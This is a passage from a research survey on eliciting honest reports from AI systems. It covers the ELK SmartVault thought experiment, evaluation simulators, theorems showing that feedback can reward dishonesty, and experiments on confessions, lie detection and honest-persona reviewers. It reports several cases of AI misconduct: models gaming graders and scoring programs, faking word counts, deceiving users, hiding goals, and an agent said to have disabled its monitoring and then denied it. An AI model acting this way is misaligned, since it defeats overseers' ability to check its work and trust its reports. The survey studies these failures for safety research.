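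On the vault programs, four methods beat simple baselines, but none matched a detector trained on the true answers. No method substantially closed that gap on a more realistic dataset, where the task was to tell whether code that passed all its tests was correct. The models were small and the data artificial, so these results don't show how well such methods would work now.

Extra sensors make successful tampering harder, and an attempt that fools only some of them leaves contradictory readings. But when all the readings agree and are wrong, the sensors can't reveal the error. Detectors like those of Roger and colleagues might, but only if the network's internal activity differs between the real diamond and the fake, which is the fourth premise.

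Christiano and colleagues also object to an endless race for sensors, in which the owner would keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI system itself, while powerful systems searched for ways to fool people and withheld critical information. Christiano and colleagues accept that refusing to build systems that choose plans too complicated for people to follow would avoid the risk. But they expect strong incentives for somebody to build such systems anyway if the systems work very well.

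### Results that a program can check

For some tasks, evaluators don't need the system's knowledge because a program can check the result. *X-Coder* (2026) describes an inspection of 700 attempts at programming problems by a model trained with reinforcement learning. Sixty contained a shortcut, and in 56 of these the model had written the expected answers to the sample cases into its program. The shortcuts earned almost no credit on good tests that the model could not see. Fifty-nine of the 60 attempts failed every hidden test, and the other also contained a correct general solution.

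Checks are less reliable when a system can interfere with them, as o3 did with the scoring program. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR was trying to estimate how long a task takes people if the model completes it half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* (2026) puts the estimate at about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, but over 270 hours if it counts as success. Every task was scored automatically, but the estimate depended mostly on a further judgement about whether the model had cheated to get its score.

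Many tasks can't be checked easily. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents inside AI companies could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to verify. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions, either to finish the task or to appear to have finished it. A reward for appearing to finish would reinforce that behaviour unless something else revealed whether the task was really finished.

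### AI help for evaluators

Evaluators can also use other AI systems to read logs, inspect code and look for mistakes. These systems can find evidence that a person would miss, but when the reward depends on their judgments, the system being trained can learn to exploit their errors too.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model answered questions about each solution, and its answers determined the reward. Accuracy improved at first, but later in training it fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions came to contain many empty assurances that the conclusion was logical and repetitions of the final answer. Including known correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. A small amount of reliable information can therefore help a lot, provided someone is able to obtain it.

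Stronger judges reduce the problem but don't solve it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tracked the criteria for which a model newly gained credit during training, and used a panel of stronger models to check whether the credit was deserved. Training with a better judge reduced the share of undeserved credit on medical and scientific tasks, but some remained throughout training. The study counted credit as undeserved only when the whole panel agreed that it was, so the true share may be higher.

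In debate, another form of assistance, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right. If one of them knows that a picture is covering the SmartVault's camera, it can win by revealing this. Debate would then bring out latent knowledge without relying on either system to be honest by itself.

The judge still needs something to check the arguments against. The reading experiment that Chandna and colleagues criticised took the idea of judges who cannot see the whole story from earlier work on debate, but the judges in that earlier work had other information that helped them tell whether an argument was correct. Debate therefore suits disputes where the winning side can point to evidence a person can verify, such as a picture taped over a lens. It helps less when the judge cannot understand the evidence, or when neither debater's arguments draw on what its network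 represents.

### How honest answers would enter training

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), wants an AI system's answers to inform people's judgement, not replace it. *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, an online exchange, describes the aim as training systems according to how much people like the actions the systems propose. If the evaluators know everything the system knows, this is ordinary training from human feedback. If the system understands something they don't, they would ask it for the key facts before judging.

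In the SmartVault, the people judging predicted footage would also ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. The answer would come from an extra component that shares the predictor's internal computation. The reward model would learn from the revised judgements, and the search would look for plans that score well under them. The evaluators would still decide how much the diamond matters, and whether keeping it is worth locking a cleaner in overnight.

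In 2022 Christiano described a version of this design with two separate rewards. One part of the system proposes plans and is rewarded based on people's AI-assisted assessment of the consequences. Another part, built on the same network, answers questions and is rewarded based on people's assessment, also AI-assisted, of how accurate the answers are. Neither part is rewarded directly for the other's task, so the answering part gets no reward for making a bad plan look good.

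The planning part might eventually devise plans too complex for the answering part to assess. Christiano questioned why one would improve while the other fell behind, since they share a network and receive the same data. This is a good reason to think the answering part would have the ability to assess the plans, but it does not guarantee that the answering part will use what the network has learned. Christiano said that his own work focuses on cases where the planning part implicitly understands something that the answers leave out.

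The reward for accuracy also comes from evaluators, so the first two premises apply to it. Evaluators fooled by the picture in front of the camera would mark "yes, the diamond is there" as accurate and "no" as a mistake. On that question, an evaluation simulator, which says what the evaluators believe, would get a higher reward than an honest system.

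## Why rewarding correct-looking answers does not guarantee honesty

Evaluators can avoid rewarding false answers about hidden thefts by asking only about scenes they fully understand. Christiano and colleagues begin with this method. A weak AI system runs the SmartVault, so people can follow everything it does and easily spot any attempt at tampering. People answer questions about these scenes, and developers train the answering component, which the ELK report calls the reporter, to give the same answers. The developers hope the reporter will stay honest when a much stronger system runs the vault and people can no longer tell what is happening.

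Rewarding correct-looking answers may teach a system to put into words what the predictor has already worked out about what is happening, since that may be the most natural way to answer. But a second way to answer gives identical results on every question people can check, so the reward does not guarantee honesty.

### Two ways to answer a question

The direct translator takes its answer from the predictor's internal model. The evaluation simulator uses only the planned actions and the predicted footage to infer what a viewer would believe.

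| "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" | Direct translator | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: a thief carries the diamond out in full view of the camera | "No", because the predictor represents an empty pedestal | "No", because viewers would see the theft |
| Hard: a thief puts a picture in front of the camera, then takes the diamond | "No", for the same reason | "Yes", because viewers would see a diamond |

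The simulator can arise without any motive to deceive. People produced the training answers by watching footage and drawing conclusions, so a reporter that reproduces those steps fits the answers perfectly. But if its answers help to score plans, the search will again favour any plan that fools people.

### What the training score can distinguish

Suppose developers train the reporter on 10,000 questions and award a point for each answer that matches the evaluators' answer. The predictor is always right about the diamond. The evaluators make 50 mistakes, all in cases where a reflection hides the pedestal during a theft and they believe the diamond is still there.

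| Evaluators' answers | Direct translator's score | Evaluation simulator's score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 predictable mistakes | 9,950 | 10,000 |
| No mistakes | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| About 50 random slips | about 9,950 | about 9,950 |

If the evaluators make predictable mistakes, training favours the simulator, which reproduces those mistakes, over the translator, which is penalised whenever it is right and the evaluators are wrong. If the evaluators' answers are all correct, the two reporters score equally well, and adding more questions of the same kind doesn't separate them. Which reporter training produces then depends on factors other than the data, such as the network's initial state or how easily training can reach each solution.

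Random slips by evaluators don't favour either reporter. If each answer has a 0.5% chance of being a slip, the evaluators' most likely answer is still the correct one, so the simulator gives that answer.

Evaluators' mistakes can reward dishonesty even if they don't happen every time. Suppose the reflection fools evaluators in 60 thefts out of 100, and nothing in the footage shows which 60. Always answering "yes, the diamond is there" earns 60 points and always answering "no" earns 40, although the diamond is gone in all 100. If the reflection fooled evaluators in only 40, the honest answer would earn more points.

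Christiano and colleagues mostly set aside mistakes in the training set and concentrate on why correct answers alone don't favour a direct translator, which reports what the AI system knows, over a human simulator, which gives the answer a person would believe. Both can score equally well in training. They think developers have several plausible ways to remove errors from the training set, and that a method able to produce a direct translator from perfect answers would probably tolerate a few bad ones.

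### Two theorems about training on feedback

Friedl and colleagues prove a theorem for each of the first two rows. They add the evaluator's answer to their causal diagram as a variable E, and give the agent a reward of 1 when its own answer equals E. The evaluator makes a *learnable mistake* if, for some question Y and some evidence the agent sees in training,

the most probable value of E given the evidence ≠ the most probable value of Y given the evidence

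where both probabilities come from the true model. The reflection that fools 60% of evaluators meets this definition, and random slips do not.

Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. A robustly capable agent is one that finds the highest-reward policy under every distribution of situations in question. That policy is to give the most probable value of E. By the result of Richens and Everitt behind Theorem 4.1, such an agent must also have learned an accurate model of the world, so its own best guess about Y differs from that value. It therefore gives an answer it does not believe. The theorem is also subject to the restrictions of Richens and Everitt's result.

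The proof shows dishonesty only on questions where an agent can learn the evaluators' mistakes. Its conclusion would also hold for an agent that copied their mistake about reflections and answered everything else honestly.

Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some in a situation outside it. Giving the most probable value of Y and matching the evaluator's judgement, E, are then two goals that reward the same answers throughout training. An agent that pursues the second goal with full competence everywhere gets a perfect score in training but repeats the evaluator's mistake in the new situation. Training may produce this agent if it does not favour any of the agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions over the others.

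The proof depends mainly on the assumption of indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. Given the assumption that any capable agent may emerge, they only have to show that one such agent is an evaluation simulator and that perfect feedback doesn't exclude it. In the abstract, they state the result more broadly, for every strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour. But gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks, reaches some solutions more readily than others, so a strategy can score behaviour alone without being indifferent.

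The theorem therefore leaves open that developers might find good reasons to expect ordinary training to produce honest reporters, or that they might reward features of the network's internal computation. It also doesn't establish how probable the bad outcome is.

Forecasters use scoring formulas that give an honest probability the highest expected score, but these formulas need the true outcome, which evaluators watching a faked video don't know. Auctions can also make honesty the best strategy, but only for bidders whose preferences are already fixed, and only while there is something to win. As Friedl and colleagues point out, eliciting latent knowledge means shaping a system so that it stays honest even when nobody will reward the answer.

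### Harder training questions

Developers could try to break the tie with questions that the two reporters answer differently. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who operates the vault, devises a theft meant to fool colleagues, and then records what happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while a colleague watching the footage checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates the colleague answers that the diamond is safe and loses a point.

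However, a reporter could simulate a more careful person, one who checks all 100 flaws. It would then catch every trick that a human operator can invent, but it would still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

AI assistants could teach people that physics, and the evaluators could then label harder cases. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest, but still see a way this could fail. Training a network to predict how proteins fold may cost much less than training one that can also explain why. If so, a predictor could learn things that people and their assistants could not learn on the same budget. A reporter could then simulate the best-informed people that budget allows instead of reporting what the predictor has learned.

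### Penalties that might favour the translator

If both reporters score perfectly on the available questions, developers can add a penalty to the training score that falls more heavily on the simulator. Christiano and colleagues examine several such penalties and reject each one once they can describe a coherent case, even an unlikely one, in which it fails.

A penalty on complexity favours the translator only if the translator is simpler than the simulator. The translator has to specify where the predictor stores each fact, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, whose size doesn't depend on the predictor's. If the simulator takes 100 pages to describe, the translator for a small predictor might take only 10. But if the predictor represents the world as physical fields, the translator might need 1,000 pages to get from fields to atoms, from atoms to objects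 and from objects to diamonds, and the penalty would then select the simulator.

Penalising computing time has a similar problem, though the translator has a better chance. It can reuse conclusions that the predictor has already reached, while the simulator has to redo a person's reasoning from the footage, some of which could be extremely slow. The penalty would still favour the simulator if the training questions were all easy for a person to reason about and the predictor were huge, because simulation would then be fast and translation slow. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a cleverly chosen set of questions would make translation faster than simulation.

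Another proposal is to penalize the reporter for relying on late stages of the predictor's computation. The predicted footage comes last, so a translator should be able to stop earlier, once the predictor has determined where the diamond is. But suppose a thief rigs the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can determine that people will believe the diamond is safe before it can determine whether the theft will happen, so the simulator finishes before the translator.

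Another penalty targets reporters that would work with many different predictors, because a simulator needs only a predictor's footage, while a translator depends on the details of one predictor. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI (2022)* compares this to testing a supposed translator of Chinese with a recording in Japanese, which only someone making things up would translate fluently. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by memorising what its own predictor looks like and giving nonsense answers for any other. It would have little to memorise if the predictor follows a few simple rules, like the laws of physics.

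Consistency checks are harder to defeat. Suppose two predicted scenes are almost identical, but a torn edge reveals the fake picture in only one of them. A simulator reports a theft in that scene but not in the other, which should make people suspicious. Developers could penalise such inconsistencies across random groups of scenes. The simulator would then have to make its answers about each scene consistent with its answers about others it hasn't seen, and answering truthfully might take less computation.

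Christiano and colleagues expect that some false but consistent story always exists. They argue that the effort of finding it depends mainly on how people check for consistency, so it need not grow with the predictor, while the effort of translating the predictor's knowledge into honest answers might. They describe this argument as far from conclusive, and think there may well be a consistency check that gives honesty a large advantage. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that the worst-case problem is solvable at about 50%.

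### What the ELK prize added

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for proposals that survived all the counterexamples it had listed. *ELK prize results* records 197 submissions, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. The Center grouped about 90% of the submissions into families and had a counterexample for each.

One winning idea was to require continuity, by penalising a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has barely changed. Imagine ten robberies in which a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, faster each time, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. The translator gives almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth robberies, but the simulator switches from "no" to "yes" because only the tenth would fool a viewer. However, a predictor might store its knowledge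 as something like sentences, in which adding the word "not" barely changes the state but reverses the meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

Many entrants proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers help a second AI system with a task such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state. Honest answers should carry useful information about that state, but a dishonest reporter could hide the same information in its choice of words. Restricting the reporter to short answers and checking them for consistency makes this harder. The remaining counterexample is a reporter that encodes the information in its answers to questions people cannot check, including whether anyone tampered with the camera.

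Another family of approaches starts with a simple predictor, for which translation is easy, and updates the reporter gradually as the predictor improves. The Alignment Research Center links this to a common view among machine-learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early will stay honest because doing so takes only small changes. It objects that a predictor may develop an entirely new way of making predictions alongside the old one. The reporter then needs a new translator, and adding a simulator may be the smaller change.

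Some counterexamples are weaker than others. For example, one proposal compresses the predictor's state until it no longer reveals what a viewer would see, and the Center was unsure whether any strategy for cheating it would be computationally feasible.

### Whether pretrained models already lean towards honesty

The SmartVault's reporter learns to answer from scratch, whereas a language model has already been trained on a vast amount of text by people who were honest, mistaken or lying. Later training mostly strengthens some of the behaviour it has picked up. If honest reporting is already a well-developed pattern, a modest number of rewarded examples might make it dominant, and a few bad labels wouldn't undo it. This is a serious objection to assuming that training favours honest answers no more than answers that only look correct.

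But predicting text also teaches a model what people believe. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a model that says breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, but might call this a superstition if asked whether it was true. Pretraining therefore gives a model some of the skills of both reporters, and researchers need experiments to find out which one it will use.

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*. They gave models a prompt containing obviously true and obviously false claims, each correctly labelled, such as "the Renaissance began in Japan", labelled false. They then asked about claims where the truth is surprising, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. A model gets these wrong if it has learned from the examples to identify what sounds true rather than what is true.

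Versions of the same model saved at different points in pretraining switched back and forth between the two. Their scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable, so the switching was not general unreliability. The labelled examples were the same each time, so this is a small real case in which something other than those examples decided between two options that fit them equally well. On a related arithmetic test, where the model could either solve a problem or continue a tempting number pattern, accuracy went from 81% to 0% and back to 81.7% within about 40 billion words and word fragments of training text.

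The instability also lets developers select saved versions that do better on tests. Wen and colleagues chose one version that did well on their tests and one that did badly, and gave both the same further training. The first was much more robust to attacks that begin the model's reply with the opening words of a harmful answer (53% against 21%). But versions that did well on one dataset often did badly on another, so a good result on surprising facts about planets wouldn't guarantee honesty about cameras.

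*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests the step from easy questions to hard ones more directly. In one method, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to judge statements about much harder matters. They compared this with methods that use no correct answers, such as searching for a feature that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation.

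The probe, trained only on comparisons of numbers, sometimes transferred well. It ranked malicious computer commands as more suspicious than safe ones 87% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 67% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter model.

Other results were closer to what the evaluation simulator would predict. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Changing the tense of a solution lowered accuracy by less than 2 points for most methods. In another test, Canavan and colleagues asked which political statements were factually correct. For every method except one that combined many probes, the answers followed the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy.

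The study used Llama 3.1 models without further training, which answered without written reasoning. Much stronger models now exist. The study also left out methods that retrain the whole network. Still, it shows that a method can appear reliable on standard tests and then track something other than truth. Such a failure could go unnoticed where nobody knows the correct answers.

### Random errors and consistent ones

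Language models learn well from data full of mistakes, but whether a few errors by evaluators matter depends on the kind of error. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He measured the probability a model gave the correct solution, as a share of the total for that solution and every wrong one his program could have generated. A model that only copied the frequencies in its data would score 50%.

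When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solutions a share of 59.0%, but smaller models showed no such preference. When every wrong solution to a type of problem followed the same false rule, the correct solutions' share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at all model sizes. Krestnikov attributes the shares below 50% to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter, so the models had no preference for the truth.

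He then tested models with up to 3 billion parameters on errors whose form was either random or predictable from the problem. The correct share was 55% with random errors and 43% with predictable ones. However, models still preferred the correct solution over one false rule, and the data contained far more errors than a careful labelling project would. Still, the results fit the distinction that Friedl and colleagues draw between noisy mistakes and systematic ones, such as those produced by a picture that fools every viewer.

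### Guessing how the evaluator will judge

Developers can make a simulator's task harder by varying who judges an answer and what evidence they check, because a simulator has to predict its evaluators and a translator does not. Evaluators can also use an honest answer to find evidence they would otherwise have missed.

Suppose the diamond is gone. Let v be the chance that evaluators confirm the theft after the reporter truthfully says "no", and p the chance that they discover it after the reporter falsely says "yes". If the reporter gets one point for each answer the evaluators accept, honesty scores v on average and lying scores 1 − p, so honesty scores higher whenever v + p is greater than 1. A picture over the lens is easy to confirm once someone has mentioned it. If v is 0.8 and p is 0.3, honesty scores 0.8 and lying scores 0.7. Confession training, which the next section describes, relies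 on honesty having this same advantage.

For a theft too elaborate for people to confirm, v might be 0.1 and p 0.05, so lying would earn 0.95 and honesty 0.1. Surprise inspections and heavier penalties for exposed lies would make lying less rewarding, but only for thefts that somebody can expose. Uncertainty doesn't rule out simulation either. The Alignment Research Center considered proposals to hide random parts of the reporter's input, but worried that a simulator would just choose the best answer given its uncertainty.

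Developers could instead tell the model how they will judge it. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) add a description of the evaluator to every training prompt. The model learns to attribute flawed feedback to that evaluator's particular flaws. After training, the developers describe a better evaluator than any in the data and hope the model will behave as that evaluator would want.

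In their first experiment, the researchers trained a Llama model on political writing with a progressive or conservative slant, labelling each example with its slant. They then gave the model the label "UNBIASED", which it had never seen in training. A language model judged 64.8% of its answers even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 49.4% after training with shuffled labels. The original model scored 82.0% before any of this training, so the labels reduced the effect of the biased data but did not make the model fairer than it had been.

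The second experiment used reinforcement learning. A user proposed the answer to a one-digit addition problem, and the model had to say whether it was correct. When the sum was wrong, the model earned 1 for saying so and s for agreeing, where s measured how easily the evaluator was swayed. In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and a label in the prompt stated its value. The researchers then tested the model with the label set to zero. Across nine training runs, it approved an average of 21.6% of wrong sums, compared with 47.9% for models trained without labels. The model learned to follow the label in six of the runs and kept agreeing with the user in the other three.

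The reward explains why the unlabelled models didn't improve. If s was spread evenly over its range, the average reward for agreeing with a wrong sum was 1, the same as for correcting it. Honesty then earned no more reward than flattery, and the models stayed close to the 47.4% they had started with.

The labels broke the tie because the model could learn from them when honesty earned more reward. For every s below 1, correcting the user earned more reward, so the training data already included evaluators who rewarded the right behaviour. The developers could also check each sum themselves. Neither condition holds for a theft that no available evaluator can detect.

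The Alignment Research Center raised a related objection in 2022, when entrants proposed training a model on a numbered series of increasingly careful judges, then asking it how a judge numbered far beyond the last one would answer. The model might instead predict what its training process would produce for that number. If training could never produce the number, the most likely explanation for its appearance is an accident. The same objection applies to a label describing an evaluator who misses nothing. No training example would establish whether the label refers to what the predictor represents about the vault or to what a very careful person would conclude from the footage.

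## Experiments in getting models to report on themselves

Language models already answer questions about their own conduct, so researchers can measure how honest those answers are. METR found that o3 sometimes correctly answered that its shortcut went against the user's wishes. But an October 2026 ABC News article, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, reported that an OpenAI agent had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it.

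### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that can write a second output, called a confession, after its normal answer. The confession lists each requirement the answer should have met, including those the user only implied, and whether the answer met it. It also includes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

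A separate reward model scores the confession on how complete its list is, how accurate its verdicts are and how well it covers the uncertainties. This score never changes the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats and admits it keeps the reward it got by cheating, for reasons the next section explains. The separate reward model works without an answer key showing whether the model really complied, so OpenAI can add confessions to any training task, not just those designed to test honesty.

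OpenAI tested the model on datasets designed to provoke cheating, rule-breaking, scheming and hallucination. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of all answers, including those with no fault. If a fifth of the answers were faulty, for example, the model would have failed to confess about 22% of those.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that confessions work because admitting a fault is easier than hiding it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the reward model, so training favours the trick. Even if the model could also trick the confession judge 50% of the time by denying what it did, training would still favour an honest confession as long as the judge accepted one more than 50% of the time. That should be easy, because the model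 can show how it cheated.

An experiment with a weak judge supports this argument. OpenAI trained a model on requests such as writing a letter from a chef in sentences that alternate between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge caught fewer and fewer of the faulty letters. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly every failure. Checking a sentence that a confession identifies is much easier than finding the errors in a whole letter.

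Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had behaved badly, the trained model more often reported the behaviour as a failure instead of saying it was unsure whether the behaviour had occurred.

Results got worse on one test, in which the model read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the failures on this test, the trained model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it was trying to avoid exceeding the limit.

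Barak and colleagues also expect confessions to miss faults that nobody thought to ask about. Such faults may be easier to find in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. But confessions still work when the model writes no reasoning.

### More honest or more thorough?

Sam Marks, whose group at Anthropic studies similar methods, asked whether confession training had made the model more honest or only more thorough. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without it, and the training tasks didn't specifically encourage dishonest confessions, so there may have been no dishonesty to remove. The OpenAI researchers had found no deliberate omissions of faults in the trained model's mistaken confessions. They then checked the untrained model and found none there either.

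Marks concluded that the trained model had probably just become better at the task, for instance by being more comprehensive. Boaz Barak and Gabriel Wu, two of the OpenAI researchers, agreed with Marks that their tests provoked bad behaviour but not necessarily dishonest confessions. However, the judge they used in testing had different instructions from the one used in training, and only had to check whether the confession revealed a particular kind of misconduct. This made it unlikely that the model had merely learned what the training judge rewarded. Wu thought longer confessions might explain some of the improvement, since they are more likely to mention the misconduct, but he didn't rule out a gain in honesty.

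Wu also pointed to the word-count experiment, where the model had learned on its own to trick the judge and still learned to confess. Marks expected confessions to stay just as accurate without confession training, and perhaps improve. He based this on unpublished experiments with a model that had learned to cheat at coding. OpenAI had not trained a comparison model on the word-count task without confession training, so the experiment does not settle the disagreement.

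Wu argued that, for most purposes, trying harder to get the right answer is close to being more honest. That is reasonable if the evaluator only needs to learn about faults the model would otherwise overlook, but the extra effort doesn't help if the model has a reason to hide what it finds.

### Faults that are safer to leave out

The confession reward could itself give a model a reason to hide a subtle fault. Suppose a model has tampered with a measurement, and the judge has only a 0.1% chance of noticing. If the model explains the tampering, the judge has a 5% chance of misunderstanding and marking the confession as inaccurate. If an accepted confession earns one point and a rejected one earns nothing, explaining the tampering earns 0.95 on average, while confessing only to a few trivial flaws earns 0.999.

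The OpenAI researchers replied that they were exploring judges with more computing time than the model being judged. They were also adding a heavy penalty for leaving out any tampering or judgement call. In this example the penalty would have to exceed 49 points to make the honest confession worthwhile, and it would have to be larger if the tampering were harder to notice.

The critic who raised the problem suggested a bonus for the worst fault that a confession accurately reports. A bonus of just over 0.05 points would be enough here, but it would have to be about four points if the judge understood the explanation only 20% of the time.

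### From small admissions to large ones

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested whether a model that learns to admit small errors will also admit much more serious things. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one. Each time, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. They trained GPT-4.1 on these 770 short conversations, including the false answers.

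They then gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective and instructed it to keep that objective confidential. In one, it had to book travel for a group of visitors while secretly choosing only American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more. In another, it had to plan a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside address. Afterwards, an interrogator asked the model whether it had any hidden goals.

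Ordinary GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden goal. The trained model nearly always admitted to its hidden goal, and almost never claimed to have one when it had none. Li and colleagues report that the F1 score, which combines the share of hidden goals found with the share of admissions that were correct, rose from 0 to 0.98. When questioned further, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its goal, depending on the task, while the ordinary model revealed none. On three of the four tasks, the trained model revealed as much even when its instructions supplied an innocent cover story.

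The method worked only when the model was also trained on the false answers. When the researchers supplied those answers but trained the model only on the admissions, it revealed no details on any task. Marks's explanation is that GPT-4.1 already admitted such errors before training, so training on the admissions alone had nothing to correct. In a separate test, training on the false answers alone reduced the accuracy of its admissions from 99% to 72%. The full method therefore made the model less honest on simple questions and corrected this at the same time.

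Li and colleagues also tried hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. When they trained it to call the correct answer true, it mostly stopped admitting hidden objectives, but when they trained it to call its own wrong answer true, much of the effect returned. The effect depended mostly on whether an admission matched the model's beliefs, which is how Friedl and colleagues define honesty.

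Two features of the tests make the F1 score less impressive. First, the hidden objective was written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to repeat something it had read. An objective acquired through training might be much harder to describe. Second, the same instructions required secrecy, so the model may have admitted the objective because it had become less obedient. Training did reduce how often it followed its system instructions over a conflicting user request, from 72% to 61%. Li and colleagues think this probably contributed to the admissions but was not the main cause.

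### Comparing honesty techniques

In November 2025, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic compared several techniques in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*. They used five settings in which models say things they appear to believe are false. In three of these, researchers had trained the models to lie. Training on honest self-reports about unrelated subjects raised the average honesty rate across the five settings from 27% to 52%. Training instead on general examples of honest behaviour raised it to 65%, according to *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary of the study.

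Wang and colleagues also tried to create a separate output that would always be honest, an idea that confessions depend on. They trained the model to be honest in a part of its response marked off by special tags. In some versions, they also trained it to lie outside the tags when answering the same questions, or to write in an unusual style inside them. The models repeated the same lies inside the tags, and none of these methods worked better than training the model to be honest in its ordinary answers and adding the tags only afterwards.

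Marks still expects a separate honest output to be possible, because reasoning models sometimes write openly about cheating or deceiving someone before giving an answer that conceals it. The results on confessions made Barak cautiously optimistic. Neither group had yet tested confessions on a model that would otherwise lie in them.

Another approach is to ask a model afterwards whether it lied. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, researchers got openly available models to lie in 12 settings, then trained the same models to answer "did you lie?" They measured the results by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Training raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie. On new kinds it was only about 0.70 to 0.75, and larger models often did better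 without this training.

It is also unclear how many of the models in these studies were lying. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving point out that a model trained to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. It might have come to believe the sky is green, or learned to produce the sentence as a reflex. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to misbehave, and for most families they found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. If a lie detector fails on such a model, the reason may be that the model wasn't lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving therefore built 13 models of their own and checked the models' written reasoning for the hidden beliefs.

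Researchers can avoid this problem by studying models that became dishonest through ordinary development. Jakkli, Marks and Nanda (2026) used Qwen3 models, whose Chinese developer trained them to censor politically sensitive topics. The models often make false statements about the Tiananmen protests or Falun Gong, but occasionally answer correctly, which shows that they have the information. General honesty training was again among the most reliable techniques.

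### A second personality

If training a model to be honest also changes its normal behaviour, developers may have to trade one against the other. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) avoided this by putting an honest reviewer into a small set of extra weights that stay off while the model works. Once the model has answered, they switch these weights on and insert a prompt asking for a review. The reviewer, which they call the honest persona, writes an explanation, then a verdict of pass or fail.

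To produce training examples, another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote tasks with two sets of instructions, one neutral and one designed to encourage bad behaviour. It then reviewed the responses, knowing which instructions had produced each, information that someone who saw only the response would lack. Dietz and colleagues chose this method because a reviewer trained on judgements that any outsider could make might learn to imitate an outsider, as an evaluation simulator does.

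They tested the method on an auditing benchmark from Anthropic, using a copy built from Llama-3.3-70B. This model had learned from invented documents that reward models have strange preferences, such as a preference for responses that mention countries' populations in brackets. It had then learned to exploit these preferences and deny doing so.

| Reviewer | Exploiting responses caught | Clean responses cleared | Average accuracy |
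|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without the honest persona | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| An ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

Dietz and colleagues compare their 96% accuracy with a baseline of almost zero, which only reflects the model's failure to admit any of its exploits. The ordinary Llama is a fairer baseline, and the gain over it is still large. Accuracy was also 96.0% when they removed every topic related to cheating from the training data. However, they trained each version only once and reported the best result from two to four review prompts.

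The persona sometimes named the invented study from which the model had learned the preferences, so it must have had access to information that an outsider lacks. But this doesn't show that it was reporting why the model wrote a particular response. The persona runs on the same network, so it could have matched the population figures in the response to a preference learned in training. It also often listed the preferences when the researchers activated it in an empty conversation, where there was no response to explain.

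Another comparison suggests the same conclusion. In some versions, the extra weights did not affect how the network processed the response, so the persona had access to the exact internal states that had produced it. These versions were less accurate, at 84.8% and 87.3%, than those that processed the response again with the extra weights switched on.

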